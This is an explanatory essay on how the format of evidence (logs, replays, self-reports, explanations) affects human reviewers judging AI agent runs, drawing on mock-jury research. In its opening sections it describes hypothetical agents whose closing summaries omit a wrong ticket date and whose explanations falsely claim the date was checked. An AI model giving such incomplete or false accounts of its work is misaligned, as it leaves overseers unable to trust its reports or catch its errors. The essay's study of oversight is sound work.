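# How the format of evidence affects human reviewers' trust in AI agents

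## The records an AI agent leaves and how to measure a reviewer's judgment

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. A user states a goal in plain language, and the agent makes a plan and carries it out by visiting websites, running code, editing files or making payments. Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the user hands over both the task and the discretion over how to do it. A run is one attempt at one task, from the user's instruction to the agent's closing message.

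A reviewer is a person who judges whether an agent's run was sound, usually after it has finished. Reviewers may be developers, customers or safety evaluators. Few of them watched the agent work, so they judge from a record: a list of actions, a recording, a summary or an explanation. The agent itself often writes the summary and the explanation, so it matters whether the same run looks more trustworthy in one form than in another. No published experiment appears to have shown reviewers the same agent runs in all four forms. The available evidence comes from experiments on jurors, experiments on people who answer questions with an AI's help, and a smaller body of work on agents themselves.

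### One purchase in four forms

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) uses the purchase of museum tickets to illustrate the mistakes a user has to catch, such as tickets for the wrong day. Suppose a user asks for two adult tickets for Saturday 14 March. Saturday has sold out, the booking page switches to Sunday, and the agent buys the Sunday tickets. The wrong date is an anomaly, which is something in a run that should make a reviewer reject the run or investigate.

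The action log of this run might look like this:

```
1  open   ticket page       -> page loaded
2  click  "14 March"        -> page reloaded, date: 15 March
3  set    adults = 2        -> total: $48
4  click  "Continue"        -> basket: 2 adults, 15 March
5  click  "Pay"             -> order confirmed
```

The software around the agent writes these lines, one for each tool call and its result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, stress that the agent does not write this log, which makes it a standard for testing what the agent did write. The wrong date appears in the log twice. The log omits the agent's reason for continuing and anything on the page that no tool returned, such as a greyed-out Saturday. A reader can check the log against the museum's confirmation email, but needs the user's request to see that 15 March is the wrong date.

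A replay is a video, a live view or a series of screenshots, again produced by software without the agent's involvement. A reviewer of the ticket run would see the calendar with Saturday in grey and Sunday highlighted, but perhaps only for a second among the scrolling and cookie banners. A replay misses anything that happens off screen, and screenshots taken at intervals also miss what happens between them. Reviewers can check the replay and the log against each other.

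The agent also writes a self-report, a closing summary of its work: "I've bought two adult tickets for your museum visit on Saturday. The total was $48 and the confirmation is in your inbox." It doesn't mention the reload or the sold-out day. Leaving out this much is ordinary, since agents' reports mention only a small share of their actions. The reader could compare the message with the log or the email, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that a developer more usually reads the message, perhaps glances at the changed code, and moves on.

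An explanation is text written to justify an answer or action, often afterwards. For the tickets, it might read: "I used the museum's own site to avoid reseller fees, confirmed that the date matched your request, and chose standard admission because the exhibition costs extra." The claim about the site is true and easy to check. The claim about the date is false, and it would stop a reader from checking the date. Only the explanation gives reasons, and these are the hardest part to check because there is no outside record of why the agent acted. The model's reasoning text, which it produces before an answer or action, may not reflect what caused the action either. Passi and Singh consider an agent's narration of its own conduct a poor substitute for a usable record, since a coherent account can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

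Real interfaces mix these forms. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for a web-browsing agent, which displays the plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, a live browser view, screenshots and a final answer. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the on-screen log, three items had been added to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held two. The text beside each action in these interfaces may be the model's own description, so a reviewer can't tell from the label "log" whether the model wrote the entries.

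Reviewers need the record even when the result is correct. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance. The scientists found the error only when they went through the agent's steps.

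### Too long to repeat, too long to read

For many agent runs, it is no longer practical for a reviewer to redo the task or read everything, though either could settle most doubts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, rates agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A reviewer would need two working days to redo a 16-hour task.

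Reading everything an agent writes also takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh report that a team of five agents produced a log of 90 messages and 7,230 words when given just a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a machine-learning research run that generated about 13 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the text. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even non-technical staff there would need half their week to read all that their agents write.

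Sampling a few pages is risky because the evidence for one decision is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this difficulty. In one of its examples, a program that should accept only exact matches instead accepts answers with similar meanings. Such changes alter what the score means, but every existing test still passes. A person or software therefore has to shorten the record before a reviewer sees it.

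### What studies call trust

Researchers use the word "trust" for at least three measurements. Stated trust is a reviewer's questionnaire rating of how far she trusts the agent. Confidence is how sure she feels of her verdict on a particular run. Acceptance is whether she lets the run stand or objects. A reviewer may distrust agents in general but feel certain that the museum tickets from one run are fine, and accept them.

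*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault.

Acceptance, for its part, is only an error when the run is faulty. Accepting an AI's output when it is wrong is overreliance; accepting it when it is right is what everyone wants. A format that raises acceptance may have reassured people about sound runs or may have hidden the faults in bad ones, and the overall acceptance rate cannot distinguish the two. (Some experiments also ask for a verdict before and after an explanation, to catch a reversal, in which a reviewer drops a correct objection.)

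### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for objecting

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions from the 1950s, separately measures how well people tell cases apart and how readily they object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who supervise AI. For a reviewer checking an agent's runs, the hit rate H is the share of faulty runs flagged, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound runs flagged.

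The theory supposes that every run gives the reviewer some amount of apparent evidence of a fault. Faulty runs give more on average, but the two groups overlap, and each forms a bell curve. The reviewer draws a line somewhere along the scale and flags whatever lies beyond it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the line, measured from the point midway between them:

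d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the average. Half the curve lies below the average, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell faulty runs from sound ones. A high c means she needs a lot of apparent evidence before objecting, and a negative c means she objects readily.

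Take 200 runs, 20 of them faulty, and let comparable reviewers judge them in two formats.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs flagged, of 20 | 14 (H = 0.70) | 10 (H = 0.50) |
| Sound runs flagged, of 180 | 18 (F = 0.10) | 5 (F = 0.028) |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.91 |
| c | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Runs accepted | 168 | 185 |
| Faulty runs accepted | 6 | 10 |
| Correct verdicts | 88% | 92.5% |

For format A, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so the curves are 1.81 apart after rounding. For format B, the values are 0 and −1.91, so the curves are 1.91 apart. Format B's reviewers accept more runs, so they trust the agent more on the behavioural measure. They let through half of the faulty runs, compared with 30% for format A's reviewers, yet the two groups discriminate about equally well. With only 20 faulty runs, each d′ has a standard error of roughly a third, so the gap of 0.1 is too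 small to be informative. The gap in c is about two and a half times its standard error, if the verdicts are independent. Percent correct would badly mislead a designer here, because it favours format B. Sound runs outnumber faulty ones nine to one, and format B's reviewers accept more of the sound runs.

Whether format B's higher threshold is a mistake depends on what errors cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule, which in the present terms reads: object when the evidence is more likely to come from a faulty run than from a sound one by a factor of at least

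β* = (sound runs ÷ faulty runs) × (stake on a sound run ÷ stake on a faulty run)

where the stake is the difference in value between a right and a wrong verdict. The factor at which reviewers actually object is e raised to the power c × d′, if the two curves have equal width. That comes to about 2 in format A and 6 in format B. With nine sound runs to each faulty one, format A's threshold suits a setting where a missed fault matters some four and a half times as much as a false alarm, and format B's a setting where it matters about 1.4 times as much. For a museum ticket format B may be good enough. For an agent with write access to a hospital's records even format A looks lax.

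In a small study, a reviewer may flag all 20 faulty runs, which makes H equal to 1 and z(H) infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of faulty runs flagged and 1 to the total number of faulty runs, so H becomes 20.5/21, or 0.976, and z(H) is about 1.98.

Experiments have found shifts in the threshold without a loss of sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with people who had no AI help, the threshold (c) was 0.19 lower for those who saw only the AI's recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. People with AI help therefore needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Lay participants solving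 word puzzles differ from reviewers checking an agent's run, but the study shows that measuring accuracy alone can miss a shift in the threshold.

Added detail can also make a judge more suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models, rather than people, review restaurant recommendations with increasingly long accounts of how the assistant had checked its work. The models could always see the evidence that exposed each error, and they caught at least 99% of the errors at every length. But as the accounts got longer, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

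A format can reduce sensitivity itself by removing evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists hidden, delayed and fragmented cues among the things that degrade monitoring. The ticket agent's self-report is an extreme case because it would read the same if the agent had bought a ticket for the right day. A reviewer who sees only that report has a d′ of 0 for this fault, however suspicious she is.

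### How far reviewers resemble jurors

Jurors must reach a yes-or-no verdict from accounts of a crime they did not see, and psychologists have for decades varied the form in which mock jurors receive those accounts. Hicks (2017), in *Stimulus Material Format Effects on Juror Sensitivity to Eyewitness Accuracy Factors*, describes the verdict in the same terms as above. Convicting a guilty defendant is a hit, convicting an innocent one is a false alarm, and the standard of proof is the criterion. A judge's instructions or a sympathetic victim can move the criterion without making jurors better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

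Researchers in both fields also need to know the truth independently of the verdict. Ronald Cotton, tried for rape in 1984, was convicted and later proved innocent by DNA, but data drawn from verdicts would count his conviction as correct. Psychologists avoid this problem by staging events. In a 1979 experiment that Hicks reviews, Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson staged the theft of a calculator, so they knew which of 42 witnesses had correctly identified the thief. The correlation between mock jurors' belief in a witness and the witness's accuracy was only 0.08. Experimenters plant errors in an AI's work for the same reason.

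Hicks also borrows a distinction from the psychologists Cutler and Penrod between knowing that a detail matters and letting it affect the verdict. The distinction applies well to reviewing AI agents, since a reviewer can read "15 March", understand that it is the wrong day, and still approve the purchase because the rest of the record looked orderly.

A reviewer's position differs from a juror's in several ways. In court, the other side's lawyer cross-examines the witness, but nobody has the job of arguing that the agent bought the wrong tickets. A juror hears one case and receives a standard of proof from the judge, while a reviewer may face dozens of runs in a day, most of them sound, and sets her own threshold. Jurors also use a witness's face and voice to judge honesty. An agent's self-report has neither, and because it describes the agent's own conduct, it is more like a defendant's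 statement than a bystander's. Jury findings about whether people notice and use a detail in a transcript or a summary therefore carry over to agents more safely than findings about a witness's manner.

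## One robbery testimony shown as video, sound, transcript and summary

A jury study comes closest to the missing four-format experiment on agents. Hicks gave 594 students at the University of California, Riverside, the testimony of one eyewitness to a robbery. Some watched it on video, some heard only the sound, some read the full transcript and some read a one-page summary. Each student decided whether the defendant was guilty. The study was part of her 2017 dissertation, and Hicks and Clark (2020) published it as *Persuasiveness and sensitivity to witnessing conditions depend on how testimony is presented*.

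### A robbery by day and by night

Hicks adapted the testimony from a preliminary hearing about a real robbery at a drive-through cash machine. A man pushes a gun through the car window and demands money, and the driver throws her backpack at him. In one version she has a good view of him, seeing his face and dreadlocks for a minute or two at two in the afternoon. In the other it is eleven at night and very dark, the man has his hood up, and she sees only his eyes, for less than a minute. In both versions she later picks the defendant out of a set of photographs and points to him in court.

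Actors performed the two scripts in a county courtroom, with the camera roughly where the first juror would sit. The sound format used the same recording without the picture, and the transcript followed it word for word. The summary condensed about 18 pages to one but kept the time of day, the lighting and how much of the robber the witness could see.

The video showed only the witness talking about the robbery, whereas a replay of an agent's run shows the run itself. An agent reading its self-report aloud would be a closer match. A conviction corresponds to a reviewer accepting a run, because convicting means believing the witness. A student who convicts on the night-time version therefore resembles a reviewer who accepts a run because of a badly supported report.

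### Verdicts on strong and weak evidence

Hicks dropped 14 students who could recall no more than two of four basic facts, which left 580.

| | Video | Sound | Transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty verdicts, good view | 70% | 80% | 72% | 66% |
| Guilty verdicts, poor view | 51% | 53% | 22% | 26% |
| d′ | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| c | −0.28 | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Here, d′ measures how much the verdicts responded to the strength of the evidence. A guilty verdict counts as a hit when the witness had a good view and as a false alarm when she had a poor one. d′ does not measure accuracy here, because the story has no true culprit, and a man the witness barely saw may still have robbed her. The dissertation prints d′ values of 0.556 for video and 0.896 for sound, but its own percentages give the lower values in the table.

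When the witness's view was good, the differences between formats were small enough to be due to chance. When it was poor, about half of the viewers and listeners still convicted, compared with about a quarter of the readers. Transcript readers responded to the evidence significantly more than viewers or listeners did. With about 145 people in each format, the differences between video and sound, and between transcript and summary, were small enough to be due to chance.

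Hicks argues that reading did not simply make people more sceptical, since general scepticism would have lowered convictions in the good-view case as well. The values of c suggest that viewers and listeners convicted more readily overall and also distinguished the strong case from the weak one less well.

This may help explain why older experiments on format disagree. Bermant and colleagues found in 1974 that readers convicted more often than listeners, while Juhnke and colleagues found the reverse in 1979. Bermant's team gave everyone the same murder evidence. A study with one version of a case can show whether format changes how often people convict, but not whether they use the evidence better or worse. The same would be true of a study that showed reviewers only correct agent runs, or only faulty ones.

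Jurors should convict only when they have no reasonable doubt, so Hicks repeated the analysis, counting only guilty verdicts that students gave with a confidence of 5 or 6 on a six-point scale. The transcript still had the highest d′, at 1.31, compared with 0.91 for sound and 0.39 for video. The summary fell below sound, to 0.67. Even in the good-view version, only 21% of summary readers convicted with high confidence, compared with 43% of transcript readers. The one-page summary may have given students enough information to reach a verdict without making them sure of it.

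### Noticing a weak point and using it

Hicks had expected readers to remember more of the testimony and therefore to judge better. After the verdict, she asked the students what time the robbery happened, what the lighting was like, how much of the robber the witness saw and what weapon he had. She also asked them to rate how good a look the witness got and how likely the witness was to have identified the right man.

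| | Video | Sound | Transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled all four facts | 90.1% | 84.0% | 96.6% | 90.5% |
| Link between view and rating of the look | .63 | .76 | .69 | .77 |
| Link between view and rating of the identification | .30 | .40 | .41 | .53 |
| Link between view and verdict | .19 | .28 | .50 | .40 |

The last three rows are correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In every format, students knew that the witness had a much worse view at night. Among the video viewers, that knowledge had less effect at each later step. They doubted the identification somewhat, but their verdicts changed little. Among the transcript readers, it still strongly affected the verdict. Some of the fall in the last row occurs because a yes-or-no verdict is a coarser measure than a six-point rating, but that is true of all four formats.

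Differences in memory do not fit this pattern. The listeners had the worst recall, yet their verdicts followed the evidence at least as closely as the viewers' did. The summary readers remembered no more than the viewers but made better use of what they remembered. Even when they believed the identification equally strongly, viewers and listeners convicted more often (89% and 87%) than readers of either written format (75%). The formats therefore differed mainly in how far people applied what they had noticed, which is the second half of Cutler and Penrod's distinction.

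The order of the questions weakens this conclusion. Hicks asked about the light only after the students had given their verdicts, so a viewer who never thought about the darkness while deciding could still have remembered it when asked. The answers show that viewers remembered the facts, but not that they weighed and discounted them. Reviewers of agents would need different remedies for these two failures. A prompt to check the date might help a reviewer who forgot to consider it, but might do little for one who considered it and trusted the agent anyway.

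Recall may also have been high because the testimony was short and the test was immediate. *Quality-checking the new normal* (Maeder, Yamamoto and Ewanation, 2023) used a longer case, about the killing of a police officer. Online participants either watched a 40-minute video of the trial or read its script, which was about 5,700 words long and included photographs of the actors. Those who watched did significantly worse on questions that checked their attention. People may therefore miss information in longer material, as well as fail to use what they notice, and agents' runs are usually long.

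### The older studies of written and video testimony

Before the experiment, Hicks reviewed 21 comparisons from 17 earlier articles in which researchers had varied how well a witness could see or whether the witness was right. The correlation between the quality of the evidence and the jurors' judgments averaged .243 in the ten comparisons that used written materials and .078 in the eleven that used video.

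The gap is consistent with her experiment but is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from comparing different studies. Some of the written studies used very large contrasts. In one, the witness either had good eyesight and stood five feet from the criminal in bright light, or had poorer eyesight and stood forty feet away in dim light while the criminal wore a hat and sunglasses. One of the video studies compared a thief who appeared bareheaded for 20 seconds with one who appeared in a knitted cap for 12 seconds. Jurors might well respond less to this smaller contrast in any format.

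In five of the video comparisons, jurors also had a harder task. They had to work out which witnesses had identified the right person, as in the calculator experiment. Jurors in the written comparisons did not have to do this. Without those five video comparisons, the average for video rises to about .12, which is still half the written figure.

Hicks also calculated a fail-safe number of 3, meaning that three unpublished studies with no effect would make the result only just significant. Three such studies could easily exist in a field with 21 published comparisons, so the number suggests the finding is fragile, although Hicks took it as a sign that the finding was sound. The experiment, which held the words constant, deserves much more weight than the meta-analysis.

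### Why hearing a witness might weaken the evidence

Hicks and Clark explain their results with a simple "weighted cues" model, in which a juror combines several cues and gives each its own weight. If the juror gives some of the weight to the witness's voice and manner, less remains for the lighting.

For the poor view, the sound recording produced almost the same verdicts as the video, so the voice seems to matter more than the face. Hicks cites a 2006 meta-analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that people judge a message to be truthful more often when they hear it than when they read it. Perhaps her viewers and listeners understood that the witness had seen very little but were still unwilling to disbelieve a woman who said "that's him". The actor had instructions to speak the same way in both versions, so her manner carried no information about how much she had seen, and relying on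 it could only make verdicts less accurate. In a real trial, a witness who had caught only a glimpse might hesitate, and a video would preserve that useful cue where a transcript would drop it.

The format of testimony can change how competent a witness seems. In *Juror Perceptions of Trial Testimony as a Function of the Method*, Williams, Farmer and colleagues (1975) staged a dispute over the price of land that a city had taken to widen a street. The owner claimed $15,960 and the city's expert said $8,000. Separate panels saw the trial live, watched it on colour or black-and-white video, heard only the sound, or heard two court reporters read the transcript aloud. The panels rated the owner as less competent than the expert in every version except the transcript, where the ratings were about equal. Williams and colleagues thought the transcript might have made competence harder to judge.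 It might equally have removed an advantage the expert gained from his manner. The trial had no independent measure of competence, so we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

Reading does not make people better at detecting lies in general. Unlike Hicks's study, *Video killed the radio star* (Evanoff, Porter and Black, 2014) used statements known to be honest or deceptive: 20 televised appeals by people with a missing relative, half of whom had murdered that relative. The 231 students judged the appeals from the full recording, silent video, sound or a transcript. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 54%, with no significant difference between formats. Transcript readers were the most trusting, judging about 12 of the 20 appeals honest, compared with about 10 in the other groups. Bond and DePaulo's result would predict the opposite.

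The clips lasted 17 seconds on average and gave the students little to weigh, whereas the robbery testimony included details such as the time, eleven at night, and the robber's hood. Together, the two experiments suggest that reading helps people use facts stated in the text, but does little for them when the text has no such facts. An agent's self-report that leaves out the change of date is like the murderers' appeals, because it lacks the fact a reviewer would need. The one-page summary in Hicks's experiment worked fairly well because an honest experimenter wrote it and kept the damaging details in.

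A second explanation is that the format changes how people process a message. Psychologists distinguish systematic processing, in which people examine the content, from heuristic processing, in which they rely on shortcuts such as whether the speaker seems likeable or expert. Maeder and colleagues recount that Chaiken and Eagly expected video to encourage heuristic processing and writing to encourage systematic processing. In two studies, the pair found that a likeable speaker persuaded more people on video, while an unlikeable one persuaded more people in writing. Thoughts about the speaker predicted changes of opinion among viewers, and thoughts about the message predicted them among readers. This explanation fits the robbery experiment well, though Hicks did not record what her students were thinking when they made their decisions.

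A third possible explanation is ease of processing. People notice when a message is hard to take in, but they are poor at telling why, and they tend to blame the content for problems with the presentation. Bild, Redman and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 593 people, reported in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court*. In the first, two children described a visit to the doctor and a trip to the cinema, one in clear sound and the other with an echo. Listeners could still make out the words, but they rated the child with the echo as less credible, reliable and trustworthy (3.72 against 4.07 on a five-point scale). In the second experiment, poor sound also harmed memory. Listeners recognised 66% of the true statements about the testimony, compared with 72% when the sound was clear, and wrongly accepted 38% of the false ones, compared with 32%.

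The third experiment bears most directly on the use of evidence. Participants read about a driver who had hit a child outside a school, then heard a prosecution witness and a defence witness disagree about how far away the car had been. One recording was clear and the other echoed. Ratings of the driver's guilt moved towards the side whose witness had the clear recording. People again gave information less weight because of how it had reached them, even though the analysis included only those who could state both distances correctly.

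Ease of processing does not by itself explain the robbery verdicts. If a transcript is harder to process than a video, readers should have believed the witness less in both versions, but they did so only when her view was poor. Ease of processing is more directly relevant to reviewing agents, because a well-written closing summary is easier to take in than several hundred lines of tool calls. A reviewer may give the summary more weight for that reason alone, even after reading both.

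### Experiments in which the format made little difference

Maeder and colleagues describe two studies by Pezdek and colleagues (2010) of a trial with an expert on eyewitness memory. In the first, people who read the expert's testimony found it clearer, more informative and more influential than people who watched it did. The readers could reread the text as often as they liked, while the viewers saw the video once. The expert on the video also had a flat delivery. When the researchers repeated the study with a livelier expert, most of the differences disappeared.

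In both studies, the format did not change the effects of the other things the researchers varied, such as whether the expert testified. This is the hardest result to reconcile with Hicks's, because she found that format changed the effect of the viewing conditions. Both results can be right if the disadvantage of video depends on the speaker and on which detail the jurors need to use. Hicks used only one actor and one robbery, so she cannot show how general her effect is. Maeder and colleagues found no difference in verdicts between their video and their transcript, but they had only 139 usable participants and did not compare a strong case with a weak one, so they could have missed a difference in how people used the evidence.

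The largest courtroom simulation also found little effect, but it compared a different set of formats. In *The impact of pre-recorded video and closed circuit television testimony*, Taylor and Joudo report 18 mock trials for sexual assault, held in Australia in 2005 with 210 members of the public as jurors. An actor playing the complainant testified in the courtroom, by live television link or on a recording. The format had no consistent effect on how credible the jurors found her, on their belief in the defendant's guilt or on their preferred verdicts. Sixteen of the 18 juries failed to agree, and the other two acquitted.

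In all three conditions the jurors could see and hear the complainant, and those who watched her on a screen had a large, clear picture. The trials therefore show that a good recording of a speaker can substitute for the speaker's presence. They do not test whether jurors would have responded differently if they had read her words. Every jury heard the same evidence, so the trials also don't measure how sensitive jurors were to its strength.

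### Why courts hesitate to hand over a transcript

Hicks suggests that jurors could hear the witness as usual and then read the transcript before they deliberate, which could help if readers make better use of weak points in testimony. Californian juries can already ask to have testimony repeated, but a court reporter reads it aloud. A prosecutor told Hicks that lawyers and judges would probably resist giving jurors transcripts, because they believe that jurors give too much weight to anything on paper.

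The Court of Appeal of England and Wales took a similar view in *R v Sardar* (2012), which Wheatcroft and Keogan (2017) describe in *Impact of Evidence Type and Judicial Warning on Juror Perceptions*. The jury in a rape trial had watched the complainant's recorded police interview, which in England can serve as her main evidence. The jurors also received a transcript without good reason and kept it while they deliberated, and nobody warned them against giving it too much weight. The court held that the prosecution had probably gained an unfair advantage and that the conviction was unsafe. Earlier rulings allowed jurors such a transcript only if they needed it to follow the recording, for instance because of a strong accent or poor sound, and required the judge to give a warning with it.

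The judges feared that jurors would study the transcript at the expense of the other evidence and concentrate on its words instead of forming a general impression of the witness. The robbery experiment suggests that attention to the words can be an advantage. It cannot settle whether a transcript draws attention away from other evidence, because Hicks's students heard only one witness, so no format could favour one side over the other. The Sardar jurors had one side's account on paper and had to remember the rest. The third experiment by Bild and colleagues had a similar imbalance, which benefited the witness who was easier to follow. A reviewer who receives an agent's tidy explanation together with a long, unreadable log faces much the same imbalance.

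Wheatcroft and Keogan tested the court's concern on 60 adults, who spent 13 minutes on a witness's account of finding an injured neighbour. A third read a transcript, a third watched a video and a third did both. Half of each group were first warned not to give the evidence disproportionate weight over their general impression of it. People who only read the transcript thought the witness less confident (2.9 on a nine-point scale) than those who only watched the video (4.2) or did both (4.6). Those who did both were also more inclined to think she was lying than those who only read the transcript (4.0 against 3.0). Format had no significant effect on how credible or accurate the witness seemed.

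Without a warning, people who had both formats rated the witness as more satisfactory than people who had only the video, 5.2 against 3.6. The court had feared this effect, but with ten people in each group the difference was not significant. With the warning, people who had both formats gave the lower rating, 3.6 against 5.4, and the difference was significant. Participants also found the task less clear when they were given the warning. Wheatcroft and Keogan see some initial support for the judges' caution in these results. However, their participants gave no verdicts and all judged the same account, so we can't tell from the study whether the warning made them better judges of the witness's evidence.

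## One murder trial told in story order and in witness order

In an experiment from the late 1980s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie had mock jurors hear the same 100 sentences of evidence from a murder trial in different orders. The conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78%, depending on the order.

### How jurors turn evidence into a verdict

The experiment tested Pennington and Hastie's "story model" of how jurors decide. At a trial, each witness knows only part of what happened, the witnesses don't appear in the order of the events, and often nobody can say what the people involved were thinking. In a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), Pennington and Hastie propose that jurors make sense of this evidence by working out a story that explains it, then base their verdict on the story instead of the original evidence.

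She builds the story from the testimony, her knowledge of similar events and her expectations of what a story contains, such as a triggering event, a goal, actions and their consequences. If the testimony leaves one of these out, she infers it. At the end of the trial the judge explains the possible verdicts, and she learns each one as a list of conditions about who did what, in what state of mind and in what circumstances. She then looks for the verdict that best fits her story. She may have to decide, for instance, whether a man "pinned against a wall" was "unable to escape", as self-defence requires. If her story doesn't meet every condition for a guilty verdict beyond reasonable doubt, she should acquit.

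How sure she feels depends partly on how well the story fits the verdict and partly on the story itself. Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, define the qualities that matter:

- **Coverage** is the extent to which the story accounts for the evidence.
- **Coherence** combines consistency (the story contradicts neither itself nor the evidence she believes), plausibility (it matches her idea of how the world usually works) and completeness (no major part or motive is missing).
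- **Uniqueness** means that no other coherent story explains the evidence.

A false story can do well by these standards. A juror judges plausibility by her own experience, and she may have inferred the motives that make the story complete. The story has to be consistent only with the evidence she believes, so she can make it more consistent by disbelieving a witness who contradicts it.

Jurors may also match stories to verdicts less carefully than the model implies. In *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008), 20 students thought aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative summary of the evidence, but only one fully considered every condition in the judge's instructions.

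Pennington and Hastie don't expect people to build stories for every decision. A doctor who has seen a pattern of symptoms many times can recognise the disease at once. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington report that the four trial judges they observed also built stories, but usually chose a verdict by comparing the story with earlier cases, such as "a typical barroom brawl". A reviewer who has checked hundreds of similar agent runs may work like those judges, while someone reviewing an unfamiliar task is in a position more like a juror's.

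### Two stories about one knife

The evidence came from a real trial in which a man the researchers call Frank Johnson was charged with murdering Alan Caldwell. *Representation and Inference in Juror Reasoning* (Pennington and Hastie, 1980) summarises the case. One afternoon in a bar, a woman asked Johnson for a lift. Caldwell became angry, pulled out a razor and threatened to kill him. Johnson went home to his wife and six children, and at some point that day he put a fishing knife in his pocket. He said he often carried it to keep it away from the children. In the evening a friend suggested a drink at the same bar, and they checked that Caldwell's car wasn't there before going in.

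Caldwell arrived about an hour later. The two men went outside, where Caldwell punched Johnson and knocked him against a wall. Moments later Caldwell had a fatal wound from Johnson's knife. The prosecution argued that Johnson had fetched the knife and come back to kill him. Johnson said that Caldwell had drawn the razor and lunged onto the knife.

Sixty people from a Boston jury pool watched a three-hour filmed re-enactment of the trial and explained their verdicts aloud. One juror, who chose first-degree murder, reasoned that, in Johnson's place, they would have gone back after a razor threat only to retaliate with another weapon, and Johnson went back with a knife. Another, who chose self-defence, reasoned that people carry weapons when they are afraid and that Johnson had good reason to fear Caldwell. This juror added that a man who fetched a knife from home for revenge would have gone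 straight back, but Johnson stayed at home for hours.

Both jurors described nearly the same sequence of events but disagreed about why Johnson had the knife, and each supplied a motive that the testimony left open. *Psychology in the Jury Room*, the Geophysical Institute's popular account of the research, reports that 45% of the events jurors mentioned when explaining their verdicts had not appeared in the testimony. Conventional upper-middle-class jurors tended to assume that Johnson had gone home for the knife, while working-class jurors more readily accepted that he always carried one.

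A memory test gave further evidence that people organise a case around a story. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) recounts that participants read 119 statements from the trial, gave a verdict and then took the unannounced test. Those who had voted guilty remembered more of the statements that belonged to the prosecution's story. They also falsely remembered more statements that followed from that story but that they had never read. Those who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story. But participants might have chosen a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it. To find out whether stories affect verdicts, Pennington and Hastie had to make one story easier to build than the other.

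### The same sentences in four arrangements

*Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) describes an experiment that used recordings of 50 sentences of prosecution evidence and 50 of defence evidence. In story order, a side's sentences followed the order of the original events, and in witness order they followed the order in which witnesses gave them at the trial. The 130 college students always heard the prosecution first, then chose between murder and not guilty. The table gives the percentage who chose murder.

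| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

On average, story order raised the conviction rate by about 22 percentage points when the prosecution used it and lowered it by about 26 when the defence used it. If the four groups were equal in size, each difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When both sides used the same order, the conviction rates were similar, at 59% and 63%, so story order did not make people more willing to convict in general.

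The sentences were the same in all four groups, so a juror who weighed only their content would have reached the same verdict in each. The experiment used one case, and nobody knows for certain what happened outside the bar, so we can't tell which arrangement led to the best verdicts or calculate d′ (sensitivity).

Better memory probably doesn't explain the difference. In 1992, Pennington and Hastie again varied how easily people could build a story. Participants remembered the evidence equally well in every condition, but their verdicts still differed. As in the robbery experiment, the format seems to have affected how people used the facts more than whether they remembered them.

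The results for confidence fit the model less well. Jurors who heard both sides in story order were the most confident, whichever verdict they gave. According to the uniqueness principle, two good stories should leave a juror less sure of either. Pennington and Hastie acknowledge that they did not predict this, but they take it as further evidence that the strength of the rival story matters. A simpler explanation is that people feel surer about evidence that is easy to follow. If so, a reviewer's confidence after reading a well-ordered record would be a poor sign that her verdict is right.

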